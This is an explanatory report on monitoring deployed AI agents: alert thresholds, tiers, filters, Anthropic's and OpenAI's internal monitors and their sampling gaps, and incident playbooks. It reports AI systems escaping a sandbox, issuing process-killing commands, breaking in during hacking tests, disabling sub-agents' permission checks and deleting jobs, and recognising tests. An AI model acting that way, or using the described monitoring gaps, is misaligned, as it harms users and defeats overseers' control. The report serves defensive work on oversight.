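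An early monitor for the coding agent might raise an alert when the agent first asks for access to files outside its project. It might produce 200 alerts for every harmful session, and responding at that point might prevent 80% of losses. A later monitor might wait for a deletion to begin, producing five alerts for every harmful session but preventing only 10% of losses. With the same costs as before, the early monitor is worth about $390,000 per harmful session and the late one about $50,000, even though the early monitor's precision is 0.5% and the late one's is 20%.

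AI developers use early-warning thresholds when they test what new models can do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, such as a major cyberattack. Because the company tests its models periodically, a model could pass a critical level between assessments. The company therefore sets lower alert thresholds, designed to warn that a later model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. It calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer.

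The buffer has to cover the progress that models make between tests and while staff prepare safeguards, though the framework gives no formula for its size. If the company tests every three months, needs two months to build safeguards, and sees test scores rise by four points a month, the buffer should be at least 20 points. With a critical level of 80, the alert threshold would be 60. If progress speeds up, the company has to test more often or lower the threshold, and the framework provides for both.

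When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans center on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or protecting its files from theft. Version 3.1 adds tracked capability levels, which cover significant risks that could appear before a model reaches a critical level.

Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks gave the company a long warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in 2025, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, according to the model family's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported that the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from six. Google had already commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulated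 complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, so the company concluded that the model was still below the critical level.

In October 2026, more than a year after the first alert, Google said it could no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical level for cyberattacks. The blogger Zvi quotes this part of the company's report in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The report adds that new safeguards are in place. The company had time to act, though outsiders can't tell how much the alert sped up work it would have done anyway.

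The jump from six to 11 challenges also shows that these measurements can be crude. With only 12 challenges, each one moves the score by about eight percentage points, and a single new model could skip a narrow buffer. Scoring also requires human judgment. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, and Google counted them only after experts concluded that the model could probably have solved them properly.

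A test also measures the ability that matters only indirectly. In 2025, Google set its alert threshold for AI research above human performance on a set of short machine-learning tasks, because it expected models to match people on those tasks long before they could do a researcher's whole job. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best results ranged from 50% to 125% of the best human solutions, but it did not reach the threshold. A threshold at human level would have triggered an alert earlier, but that alert would probably have been weak evidence of whether AI could replace researchers.

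Test scores may also understate what a model can do. Google tries to allow for this by giving models extra tools and computing time during tests. Zvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognizes tests much more often than earlier models did, and that the effect on its results is unclear. If such models perform differently in tests than in use, an alert based on the scores could come too late.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk are inherently difficult to set, because people keep finding new vulnerabilities and fixing old ones. A model's hacking ability may therefore become more or less dangerous even if the model doesn't change.

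A developer can also change its own thresholds. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the critical level is still distant, its response plan may include updating the threshold. This is sensible when the threshold was too low, since repeated alerts about harmless models would teach staff to ignore alerts. However, a company under commercial pressure could also use this option to remove an inconvenient alert. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's update, welcomes the new tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

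Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 2025. Google DeepMind then revised its method to give more weight to the harm a model would be likely to cause in the real world. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro fell below the threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on at least one biology benchmark. The change may well be an improvement, since a model that does well on biology questions can't necessarily help someone make a weapon. Outsiders could judge the change more easily if Google published results for both models under the old and new thresholds.

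## How alerts are sorted into tiers and filtered

A threshold determines whether a monitor raises an alert, but not how soon someone must respond. If every alert about the coding agent went into one queue, an alert about a session deleting a customer's database could wait behind 40 alerts about slow replies. Tiers set different deadlines for the two problems. Filters remove or combine alerts before a person sees them, so that staff can meet those deadlines.

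### What separates one tier from another

Companies can sort alerts by how severe the consequence would be, how much time is left to prevent it, whether anyone could undo it, and the monitor's confidence. These criteria fit the earlier formula for the value of an alert, p × e × L − c. Severity and reversibility determine L, the size of the loss. Time affects e, the chance that a response prevents the loss. The monitor's confidence is an estimate of p, the chance that the alert is real.

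Whether damage can be undone can matter more than how alarming an event looks. If an agent deletes a large database that a customer backs up every hour, the customer loses at most an hour of work. But if it publishes a short list of patients' diagnoses, nobody can recall the copies.

A low-confidence alert may still belong in a high tier. A 1% chance of losing $500,000 is an expected loss of $5,000, while a 90% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $900. A company that ranked alerts only by the monitor's score would handle these two in the wrong order.

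Severity is also ambiguous, because it can mean the damage an action did or the damage it could have done. In 2026, OpenAI suspended internal use of a model that had broken out of its sandbox, and added a monitor that can pause a session and notify the user. It then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low-severity, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi. The blogger points out that one of the actions rated low-severity was a command to shut down every process within the model's reach, and that a timeout limited the damage.

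Without the timeout, the same command might have destroyed hours of other people's work. It is safer to assign tiers by what an action could plausibly have done, since the next such command may not have a timeout. But a company that takes this too far will put almost every command in the top tier.

### Alarm rationalization in process plants

Process plants assign priorities through alarm rationalization, a review in which operators and engineers have to justify each alarm. ISA-18.2, the industry's alarm standard, includes this review in alarm management. For each alarm, the team records what could cause it, what would happen if nobody responded, what the operator should do and how much time the operator has. If ignoring the alarm would have no consequence, or the operator could do nothing useful, the team deletes the alarm or turns it into a log entry.

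Suppose a tank's alarm sounds when the tank is 85% full, and the level is rising by one percentage point a minute. The operator has 15 minutes before the tank overflows. If it takes five minutes to diagnose the problem and five more to reach and close the valve, the operator has five minutes to spare. If the level can rise by three points a minute, the operator has only five minutes and probably won't close the valve in time. The team then has to set the alarm at a lower level or install a valve that closes automatically.

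The team usually sets each alarm's priority using a grid that combines the severity of the consequence with the time available to respond. They agree on the grid before the review, which makes it harder for engineers to argue that all the alarms on their own equipment deserve the highest priority.

ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an equipment users' association, also recommend limiting how many alarms an operator receives. Under both, most alarms should have the lowest priority and only a small share the highest. If half of all alarms were top priority, the label would hardly help an operator decide which to handle first.

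The company with the coding agent could review its own alerts in the same way. For a deletion outside the project folder, the possible causes include a misleading instruction and a faulty tool, the consequence is lost data, and the action is to suspend the session. An engineer cannot respond in the few seconds available, so software has to act first, as the automatic valve does.

Recording the cause of each alert also reveals overlapping alerts, such as those a broken folder tool sets off. If they all have the same recorded cause and repair, the company can page someone about the deletions and attach the other measurements as evidence.

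The method works less well for AI systems than for tanks, because nobody can list every way an agent might fail. The company would need a general alert for severe behavior that matches no known cause, and would have to repeat the review when a new model changes what the agent can do.

*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a large internet company that had no process for revising its alerts. Engineers had written about 200,000 alert rules for more than 200 systems, and often treated a rule as valid indefinitely. More than 70% of the systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute. Some systems produced tens of thousands of alerts a day without a single failure. Many rules duplicated each other, and others used fixed limits, such as 40% processor use, that normal activity regularly crossed.

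### Four tiers for the coding agent

Four tiers are enough to separate the coding agent's alerts by how quickly someone needs to respond.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Response time | Responder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severe harm that is hard to undo and could happen within minutes | Software stops the session at once and pages someone | On-call engineer | The agent starts deleting a database that has no backup |
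| 2 | Severe harm that is slower, easier to undo or less certain | Within the hour | On-call engineer | The agent opens a password file that its task does not require |
| 3 | Limited harm that builds up over days | Next working day | The team that owns the affected part | The share of code that fails its tests rises from 4.0% to 4.2% |
| 4 | Events that need no action | None, log only | Nobody | The average prompt is slightly longer than last month |

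Tier 4 holds log entries, not alerts, but listing it as a tier lets engineers demote a signal without losing it.

The company also needs rules for moving an alert to another tier. One failed tool call belongs in tier 4, but the same failure in 500 sessions within an hour may belong in tier 2. An alert in the next-day queue should move up if the engineer who opens it finds that the agent has copied a customer's passwords.

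The classifier that Anthropic added to its hacking tests after the break-ins works like tier 1. When it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI described a slower top tier in March 2026. The company uses one of its most capable models (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) to check its internal coding agents for behavior that conflicts with what their users intended. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and assigns a severity to what it finds. People review higher-severity cases within 30 minutes. That may be fast enough when an agent is slowly collecting access rights it should not have, but a deletion would finish long before anyone looked. The later monitor that can pause a session addresses this weakness.

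### Merging and grouping

Before an alert reaches a person, software can check whether it repeats one already open. The simplest method is to compare a few fields, such as the rule that raised the alert, the affected component and the time. If they match, the software adds one to a counter on the open alert and sends nothing new.

The choice of fields affects how many alerts engineers receive. If the software compares session numbers, alerts from different sessions will never match, and a broken tool that affects 3,000 sessions will produce 3,000 separate alerts. If it ignores session numbers, engineers get one alert with a count of 3,000. Yu and colleagues' filtering system, AlertGuardian, similarly replaces the identifiers of individual machines and processes with a general label. On four datasets from the company's services, the filter removed about 94% to 96% of alerts with this step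 and 88% to 90% without it.

Grouping combines different alerts that probably have the same cause. The software may look for alerts that begin within minutes of each other, concern connected components, or have often occurred together. AlertGuardian uses a language model for this. Each minute, the model reads the alerts that passed the filter, along with related documents and past incident reports, and decides whether anyone needs to act. If so, it writes a summary with the likely cause, a suggested repair and up to five of the most relevant alerts.

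In the company's pilot, these decisions about whether to act were 98% accurate. At one decision per minute, or 1,440 a day, about 29 a day would be wrong. Accuracy gives needless summaries and missed faults equal weight, although a missed fault can do far more harm.

Grouping can also hide a second problem. If the folder tool breaks and a different fault starts leaking customers' data 10 minutes later, software may put both sets of alerts in one group. An engineer who repairs the tool and closes the group would also close the alerts about the leak. To reduce this risk, the company can keep tier 1 alerts out of any group that begins with a lower-tier alert, and leave a group open until each kind of alert in it has stopped.

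### Filtering out persistent and scheduled alerts

AlertGuardian was built mainly to remove alerts that occur whether or not anything is wrong. Yu and colleagues found two common kinds. Persistent alerts stay active nearly all the time, usually because someone set a threshold too low. Periodic alerts return on a schedule. For example, one machine's nightly restart set off a burst of alerts every day.

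To find persistent alerts, the software adds an artificial alert that goes off every minute. It learns which alerts tend to occur together, using both their timing and content. An alert that often occurs alongside the artificial one must be active much of the time, so it is probably noise. The software scores each alert's similarity to the artificial one from 0 to 1 and, by default, filters out alerts that score 0.7 or more.

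On one of the company's main gaming platforms, AlertGuardian cut the daily number of alerts from 300,000 to about 15,000. That is still about 10 a minute, so the company also needed the summaries. The average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21. Yu and colleagues had no comparison group, and the company introduced the filter, the summaries and better alert rules on the same platform, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

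The filter had an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines precision with recall, which here is the share of critical alerts that the filter kept. An F1 of 0.92 requires recall of at least 85%, so the filter may have discarded up to 15% of the critical alerts. The company would not necessarily have missed 15% of its failures, because one failure often raises many alerts and engineers may need to see only one of them.

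AlertGuardian removed more alerts than two simpler filters and lost fewer of the critical ones. One of those filters kept a single representative from each cluster of similar alerts, and the other dropped an alert if a similar one had occurred within the past minute.

However, a filter that treats constant alerts as noise can also hide a real fault, because a fault that lasts for weeks produces constant alerts too. If the coding agent had been leaking small amounts of customer data since before the filter's training period, the filter could learn to treat the resulting alerts as normal. AlertGuardian's developers trained it on six days of data and tested it on the next three, too short a period to reveal much about this kind of mistake.

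Engineers can suppress alerts during scheduled events. If the company releases a new version of the coding agent on Tuesday morning, it might suppress alerts about slow replies for two hours. It should not suppress alerts about deletions, because a new version could well cause deletions.

Choosing the right time window is difficult. AlertGuardian also proposes changes to the alert rules. Across the four services, engineers accepted 81% of its proposals to merge duplicate rules but only 11% of its proposals to add time-based conditions. Yu and colleagues attribute the low figure to workloads that vary too much for such conditions to be reliable. A suppression rule should therefore have an end date, so that it does not linger as security teams' exclusions do.

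### A second model that rechecks flags

Merging barely reduces the number of alerts from the coding agent's main monitor, because its 10,000 false alerts a month come from separate sessions. The company can instead have a second, more expensive model recheck each flag. If this model keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about nine harmful and 100 harmless sessions remain of the roughly 10 harmful and 10,000 harmless ones that the first monitor flags.

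A flag from each stage multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by that stage's detection rate divided by its false positive rate. This ratio is 990 for the first monitor (99% ÷ 0.1%) and 90 for the second model (90% ÷ 1%). Together, the two flags multiply the odds by about 89,000, from one in a million to about one to 11.

Multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the two stages make independent errors, and they probably misjudge many of the same sessions. If a user asks the agent to wipe an old server, both models may flag the deletion as dangerous. The second model might keep only 1% of harmless sessions chosen at random but far more of those the first monitor has already wrongly flagged.

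If half of the first monitor's false flags are hard cases of this kind and the second model keeps 20% of those cases, it passes on about 1,050 harmless sessions, more than 10 times as many as before.

| Point in the process | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Precision | Triage time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first monitor | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 834 hours a month |
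| After the second model, with independent errors | 9 | 100 | 8% | 9 hours a month |
| After the second model, with shared hard cases | 9 | 1,050 | 0.8% | 88 hours a month |

The company should therefore measure the second model on sessions that the first monitor has flagged. A test on ordinary traffic would make it look much better than it is. The second model is also more useful if it has information that the first did not, such as the user's original request or a list of the folders that have backups. Running the first model again with the same prompt would mostly repeat its errors.

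The second stage can be slow and expensive because it checks few sessions, here about 10,000 a month, or one in 1,000. Anthropic saved resources the same way when it searched its old transcripts for break-ins.

Rechecking also makes automatic stops easier to accept. Software can pause a session as soon as the first monitor flags it, then resume the session if the second model clears it a minute later. About 9,900 harmless sessions a month would lose a minute each, and only the remaining 109 or so flagged sessions would lead to a page. The less favorable case would produce more than 1,000 pages a month, about 35 a day, and the company would have to move most of them to a lower tier or improve the second model.

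### How Anthropic samples its internal traffic

Besides filtering alerts, a company may choose to check only some of its traffic. In an April 2026 report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two monitors that check its employees' use of Claude after the fact. One reads only what the model writes, and the other also reads the prompt. The share of traffic each one covers depends on where the traffic comes from. In the table, "agent tool" means the software that lets a model run commands and edit files.

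| Monitor | Traffic | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Replies with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools | 100% |
| Output only | Other replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Prompt and output | Exchanges from the most common agent tools in which the model takes an action | 25% |
| Prompt and output | Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
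| Prompt and output | An additional sample of all traffic | 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post about the company's later report, gives nearly the same rates for August.

Checking 25% of exchanges can cover more than a quarter of a session. If software picks each exchange independently, the chance of checking at least one of 10 is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. Each prompt also usually contains the earlier part of the session, so a monitor that reads the tenth exchange can see what the agent did in the second. Anthropic says this is why the 25% sample covers most prompts from the common agent tools.

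At a 0.2% sampling rate, the monitor has an 18% chance of seeing any part of a 100-exchange session, and the chance reaches 50% at about 350 exchanges. A short, destructive session would almost certainly escape notice. According to the ai.rud.is post, the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred on traffic sampled at 0.2%. The post also names a test run by the UK AI Security Institute as the main reason for the higher rating, but it isn't clear why an outside body's test would count as Anthropic's internal traffic.

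The monitor that reads prompts flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it checked, up from 0.3% for an earlier version that answered without reasoning first. The newer version caught every artificial transcript of dangerous behavior in a test set, up from 92%, but it also sent the second stage about three times as many flags for the same amount of traffic. Some of the increase in flags may reflect changes in how employees were using Claude.

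Anthropic's second stage discards 95% of these flags and summarizes the rest so that researchers see the most worrying ones first. The researchers read about 50 transcripts a week from both monitors combined, or about seven a day. OpenAI's monitor produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, which is a similar rate.

However, these two figures may respond differently to a rise in misbehavior. Anthropic's filter ranks what it finds and shows researchers the top of the list, so they might still read about 50 transcripts a week if misbehavior doubled. To detect such a change, Anthropic would have to track the share of traffic that its first stage flags. A count of alerts above a fixed severity level, like OpenAI's, should rise when misbehavior does.

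OpenAI's coverage is also much broader. It monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and says that the rest comes mainly from custom or local setups. The unmonitored share is small, but unusual setups may be riskier than average. Anthropic was not logging one employee's use of Claude when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic learned of this from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no record.

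### What filters lose

The second stage can also discard alerts that staff would have wanted to see. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake while Anthropic's monitors were working. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on to researchers. Anthropic thinks this was because the second stage focused on behavior that could contribute to a catastrophe. The deletions did not fit that description, although they clearly went against what the users wanted.

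A second stage that looks for the worst cases should therefore move other true alerts to a lower tier instead of discarding them. Under the four tiers above, a completed deletion that the team can repair would go into the next-day queue. This adds work for staff, but without the pressure of a page.

A company can check a filter for missed harm by having people read a random sample of the alerts it discards. When harm is rare, this works about as poorly as sampling sessions below a threshold. The coding agent's second model discards about 9,900 alerts a month, one of which comes from a harmful session. Engineers who read 300 of the discarded alerts have a 3% chance of finding it.

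Finding no harmful sessions in a sample is also weak evidence that a filter works. If reviewers find none in 300 random cases, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. But 1% of 9,900 sessions is 99, roughly 10 times the number of harmful sessions in the whole month, so reviewers could not use this sample to tell a good filter from one that discarded every harmful session.

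The same sample is large enough to measure common faults. If 5% of the discarded alerts needed a next-day repair, engineers would find about 15 of them and could estimate the true share to within about 2.5 percentage points, accurately enough to decide whether to loosen the filter.

When harm is rare, engineers can focus on the discarded alerts that came closest to passing. They might read the 200 with the highest scores, plus 100 chosen at random from the other 9,700. A harmful session in the first group counts once, while one in the second counts as 97 because each alert sampled represents 97 in the pool. This gives an unbiased estimate of the number of harmful sessions lost. If most of those sessions narrowly missed the cut, the estimate will also be much more precise than one from 300 random alerts. The random sample is still necessary because the second model may sometimes give a harmful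 session a very low score.

Another check compares the filter's output with problems people found in other ways. OpenAI says its monitor flagged everything its employees had reported on their own, as well as behavior they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees mostly notice obvious problems, which a monitor is also likely to catch. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated tests of the model's behavior. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by text search, or by other methods that did not rely on the monitors' scores. They found few important cases that the monitors had missed.

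A company can also test a filter by inserting transcripts it already knows to be harmful. Anthropic added five to a day of traffic, and the second stage of the monitor that reads prompts forwarded four of them. With only five cases, the true forwarding rate for such transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. To be 95% confident that a filter keeps at least 90% of harmful cases, a company would need to insert 29 and have the filter keep all of them. The result would apply only to cases like the ones inserted.

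Anthropic did not run this test on the second stage of its other monitor. It also regularly changes the filters without measuring how many harmful cases the new version filters out, so the result of four out of five may no longer describe the filter in use. Rerunning the test on a fixed set of known cases after every change would take little effort, since most of it can be automated.

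## What a response playbook contains

When an alert passes the filters, the coding agent's on-call engineer may have only a few minutes to decide whether to stop a customer's work, whom to call and what to save. The company can make most of these decisions in advance and write them in a playbook.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes response playbooks for other federal agencies, but in May 2026 it had to respond to a leak without a suitable one. A contractor had copied CISA passwords and cloud keys to a public page on GitHub, a code-hosting site, where they stayed for almost six months. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reports that CISA took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys after learning of the leak. In its review, CISA acknowledges that it had no playbook for GitHub or cloud services and spent part of the early response writing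 one. It blames the slow key replacement on the complexity of its systems, so a playbook would probably have saved only some of the time.

### The parts of a playbook

NIST's main guide to security incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), leaves the format of a playbook to each organization. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends six parts: the type of incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity, how to contain it, how to repair the system, and who to tell. An engineer working alone at night also needs to know who may act without approval and what to do if nobody can find the cause.

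The trigger is the exact alert or report that starts the playbook. Reports from outsiders should count too. A researcher at GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked keys, told KrebsOnSecurity that CISA had ignored nine automated emails about the leak. GitGuardian's scanner sends its emails to the account that exposed the data, so they may have reached only the contractor. The researcher then tried several other channels before going to a journalist.

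Each playbook needs one owner, and a deputy who takes over if the owner doesn't answer. If each misses one page in 10, independently of the other, both will miss only one in 100. The gain is smaller if a single failure can affect both, such as an outage of a paging service they share. The owner does not have to be the best engineer. Microsoft recommends that the person in command draw on experts' advice, and that everyone know who makes the decisions.

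The first check is a question that the owner can answer in a minute or two from information attached to the alert. It should separate the most common false alert from a real problem. For an alert about a deletion, the best question is probably whether the user asked for the deletion.

A playbook also specifies the containment step and who has the authority to take it. Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organization's policy specify which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry it out, and lawyers give advice first. That works for a slow problem during office hours, but if an agent is deleting files and a lawyer takes 20 minutes to answer the phone, the response may come too late to help. The company can avoid this delay by letting engineers take smaller steps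 on their own and reserving only the most disruptive ones for the commander.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. Microsoft's order is safer for a fast-moving agent. The company can largely avoid the conflict by recording sessions continuously and by freezing a session's files instead of erasing them when it stops the agent. These records matter more for AI than for most software because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so engineers often can't recreate what happened by rerunning the session. They need the original prompts, replies, tool calls, settings and model version.

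An escalation deadline sets the time when the owner should call for help, even if they feel in control. Without one, an engineer who keeps expecting to find a solution in five minutes may work alone for two hours. Microsoft adds that staff should feel safe escalating, which requires managers not to punish people for reasonable calls for help that turn out to be unnecessary.

The list of people to notify should include outsiders the system may have harmed. The TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for some of that time, and a playbook can shorten only the delay after discovery. The article's writer co-founded the security company Mitiga and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

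Finally, the playbook needs conditions for closing the alert and instructions for when the cause is unknown. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure should last, from an emergency workaround that must end within hours to a permanent change. A temporary block, like a suppression rule, needs an end date.

### A playbook for the coding agent's top tier

The playbook below is for a tier 1 alert, the deletion of data that has no backup. The time limits are examples, and a real company would adjust them after practicing.

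| Part | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The monitor flags a deletion, and no backup from the past 24 hours exists. A customer's report of such a deletion also counts. |
| Automatic action | Block the command. Pause the session and any other agents it started, and suspend their keys. Have the second model review the session within a minute. Resume if it clears the session, and page the owner if it does not. |
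| Owner and deputy | The on-call engineer owns the alert. Call the deputy after 5 minutes without an answer and the incident commander after 10. |
| First check | Did the user clearly ask to delete this data? If so, resume the session and close the alert as false. If in doubt, keep the session paused. |
| Containment | 1. End the session and revoke its keys. 2. Search the past 24 hours for similar deletions in other sessions. 3. If other customers are affected, disable the deletion tool for everyone. 4. If deletions continue, make the whole agent read-only. |
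| Authority | The engineer may take steps 1 to 3 without approval. Step 4 needs the incident commander, but the engineer may take it alone if the commander does not answer within 10 minutes. |
| Evidence | Save the full trace, the model version, the system's instructions, the list of deleted files and a copy of the workspace. Record each containment step and its time. |
| Escalation deadline | Call the incident commander 15 minutes after the page if the deletions have not stopped, or at once if more than one customer is affected. |
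| People to notify | Tell the customer within an hour of confirming the loss. Call the company's lawyer at once if the data is personal or the loss could endanger anyone. |
| Conditions for closing | The deletions have stopped. The customer has the data back or knows that it is lost. New keys work. Someone owns the permanent repair. The alert carries a label: real, false, or true but needing no action. |
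| If the cause is unknown | Leave the containment in place and hand the case to the day team. The commander decides every 24 hours whether to continue. Do not restart a disabled tool only because the alerts have stopped. |

The search in step 2 is easy to skip once the original session has ended. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can lead responders to underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere. If a faulty tool update caused one deletion, the same update may be running in thousands of other sessions.

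The second model's errors largely determine how much work this playbook creates. If that model passed on as many false flags as in the less favorable case described earlier, the engineers would soon stop following the steps carefully.

### A playbook for a quality drop

A small decline in the agent's code needs fewer instructions and no night-time response. This playbook belongs to tier 3.

| Part | Instructions |
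|---|---|
| Trigger | The cumulative test shows that the share of code failing its tests has risen from 4.0% to about 4.2%. |
| Owner and deadline | The code-quality team opens the ticket by noon on the next working day. Its manager is the deputy. |
| First check | Did the tests, the customers or the agent change? Run the current and previous versions of the agent on the same 5,000 old tasks. |
| Action | If a recent release caused the drop, the team may return to the previous version without approval. Otherwise, investigate and leave the agent running. |
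| When to escalate | Page the on-call engineer if the failure rate passes 6% or any failure destroys data. |
| Conditions for closing | The rate has stayed below 4.1% for 10 working days, or the team has accepted a new baseline in writing. |
| If the cause is unknown | After five working days, the manager decides whether to assign more people or accept the decline. |

If each session produces one piece of code, an increase of 0.2 percentage points means about 670 more failures a day, or 330 during a 12-hour night. The users' own tests catch these failures, so the harm from waiting is mostly lost time. Waking an engineer would speed up the repair by a few hours at most, and the engineer would trust the next page slightly less.

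### Containment actions and their costs

Most ways of containing an AI system also take something away from people who have done nothing wrong.

| Action | What it can stop | Main cost | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | One agent's current work | The user loses progress, and a task may be left half done | Other agents it started, or the same fault in other sessions |
| Revoke credentials | Access to files and services | Other software that uses the same keys stops working | Use of data the agent has already copied |
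| Disable a tool | One kind of action in every session | All customers lose that function | The same harm through another tool |
| Return to an earlier model version | Behavior that came with an update | Users lose improvements, including safety fixes | Faults in tools, instructions or data |
| Switch to a simpler fallback | Actions that the fallback cannot perform | Slower or less capable service | Faults in parts that both systems share |
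| Limit access | Spread to more users or systems | Legitimate users wait or lose features | Harm within the limit |
| Suspend an account | Misuse through that account | A wrongly suspended customer cannot work | Misuse through a new account |
| Pause training | Further learning of bad behavior | Idle equipment, delayed work and lost training time | Problems in versions already in use |

The disruption from these actions varies widely. Ending a session affects one user. Disabling the deletion tool for an hour would interrupt about 280 of the coding agent's roughly 13,900 sessions, if 2% of them need to delete something. A read-only fallback, which suggests commands for users to run themselves, would interrupt many more sessions but still let users get some work done.

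A narrow action may also fail to contain an agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarizes a May 2026 NIST workshop at which participants said that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can reach other tools and services. They wanted containment based on the agent's permissions and better ways to revoke credentials. The coding agent's company would therefore need a list of every key that each session holds and a way to revoke them all at once. CISA's two-day delay suggests that a company should measure how long this procedure takes before an incident occurs.

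The right action also depends on how the system works. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends resetting the memory of a model that remembers past conversations, quarantining the source documents of a system that looks up information, and disabling the tools of an agent. If a harmful instruction is stored in the coding agent's memory, ending the session will stop the first deletion, but the agent may read the instruction again in the next session and retry.

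Pausing training is one of the more disruptive steps a developer can take. After the break-ins that came to light in July 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models. The pause lasted several weeks, and some environments were still awaiting human review at the end of August. Anthropic also paused hacking tests of those models, both its own and those run by outside partners. Pausing tests carries a safety risk, because it delays evidence about what a new model can do.

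### When software should act first

People can't contain harm that is over before they are alerted. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2026 for its own tests addresses this by stopping the task before a person reviews the alert. Anthropic has asked its testing partners to use similar monitoring.

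Automatic action is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than its mistakes cause. For each flag, that means:

p × (eₐ − eₕ) × L > (1 − p) × w

Here p is again the chance that the flag is real and L is the loss from a harmful session. The share of losses prevented is eₐ if software acts at once and eₕ if it waits for a person. The average loss from a wrong stop is w.

Suppose a monitor flags the coding agent for deleting a database. If the flag is correct, stopping the session immediately prevents 90% of a $500,000 loss, while a person who arrives minutes later prevents 5%. If only 0.1% of flags are correct, stopping immediately saves an average of about $425 more per flag than waiting for the person. If a wrong stop costs a user $100 of lost work, the company should stop sessions automatically, even though 999 of every 1,000 stops will be mistakes.

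The answer reverses for slower harm. If an agent is gradually collecting access rights, a person might prevent 85% of the loss and software 90%. Having the software act first is worth $25 per flag, which is less than the cost of wrongly stopping a session, so the company should page someone and let the session run.

The cost of a wrong stop is easy to underestimate. If the agent is moving a customer's records between two databases, stopping halfway may leave both unusable. If one wrong stop in 50 causes $20,000 of damage this way, the average cost of a wrong stop rises from $100 to $500, and stopping automatically is no longer worth the cost, even for deletions. The company could fix this by pausing sessions instead of ending them, or by letting the agent finish or reverse a step that is unsafe to interrupt.

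Wrong stops also affect the busiest customers most. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, a team that runs 5,000 sessions a month will have about five wrongly stopped. Some teams may respond by moving to a product with fewer safeguards, where the company can't protect them.

A wrong stop by Anthropic's classifier does little harm, because staff can usually repeat the test. Pre-release models in hacking tests are also much more likely to do something dangerous than a customer's coding agent is. The announcement gives no rate of wrong stops, so it provides little evidence about how such a classifier would work on customer traffic. Anthropic had to modify the version it uses in training to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

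A person still has to review what the software did. Nelson and colleagues recommend considering automatic containment but also want responders to be able to choose actions by hand, in place of the automatic ones or alongside them. Reviews also give the company the numbers it needs for the formula. If nobody labels the stops, the company can't tell whether its wrong stops cost $100 or $500.

### What the published guidance covers

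Official guidance is stronger on who should decide than on what an engineer should do next. Nelson and colleagues explain that response techniques now change too often and differ too much between organizations for one fixed document to describe them. Their guide recommends assigning authority, ranking incidents by risk instead of order of arrival, and declaring an incident over only when it meets set criteria. It refers readers to CISA for worked examples.

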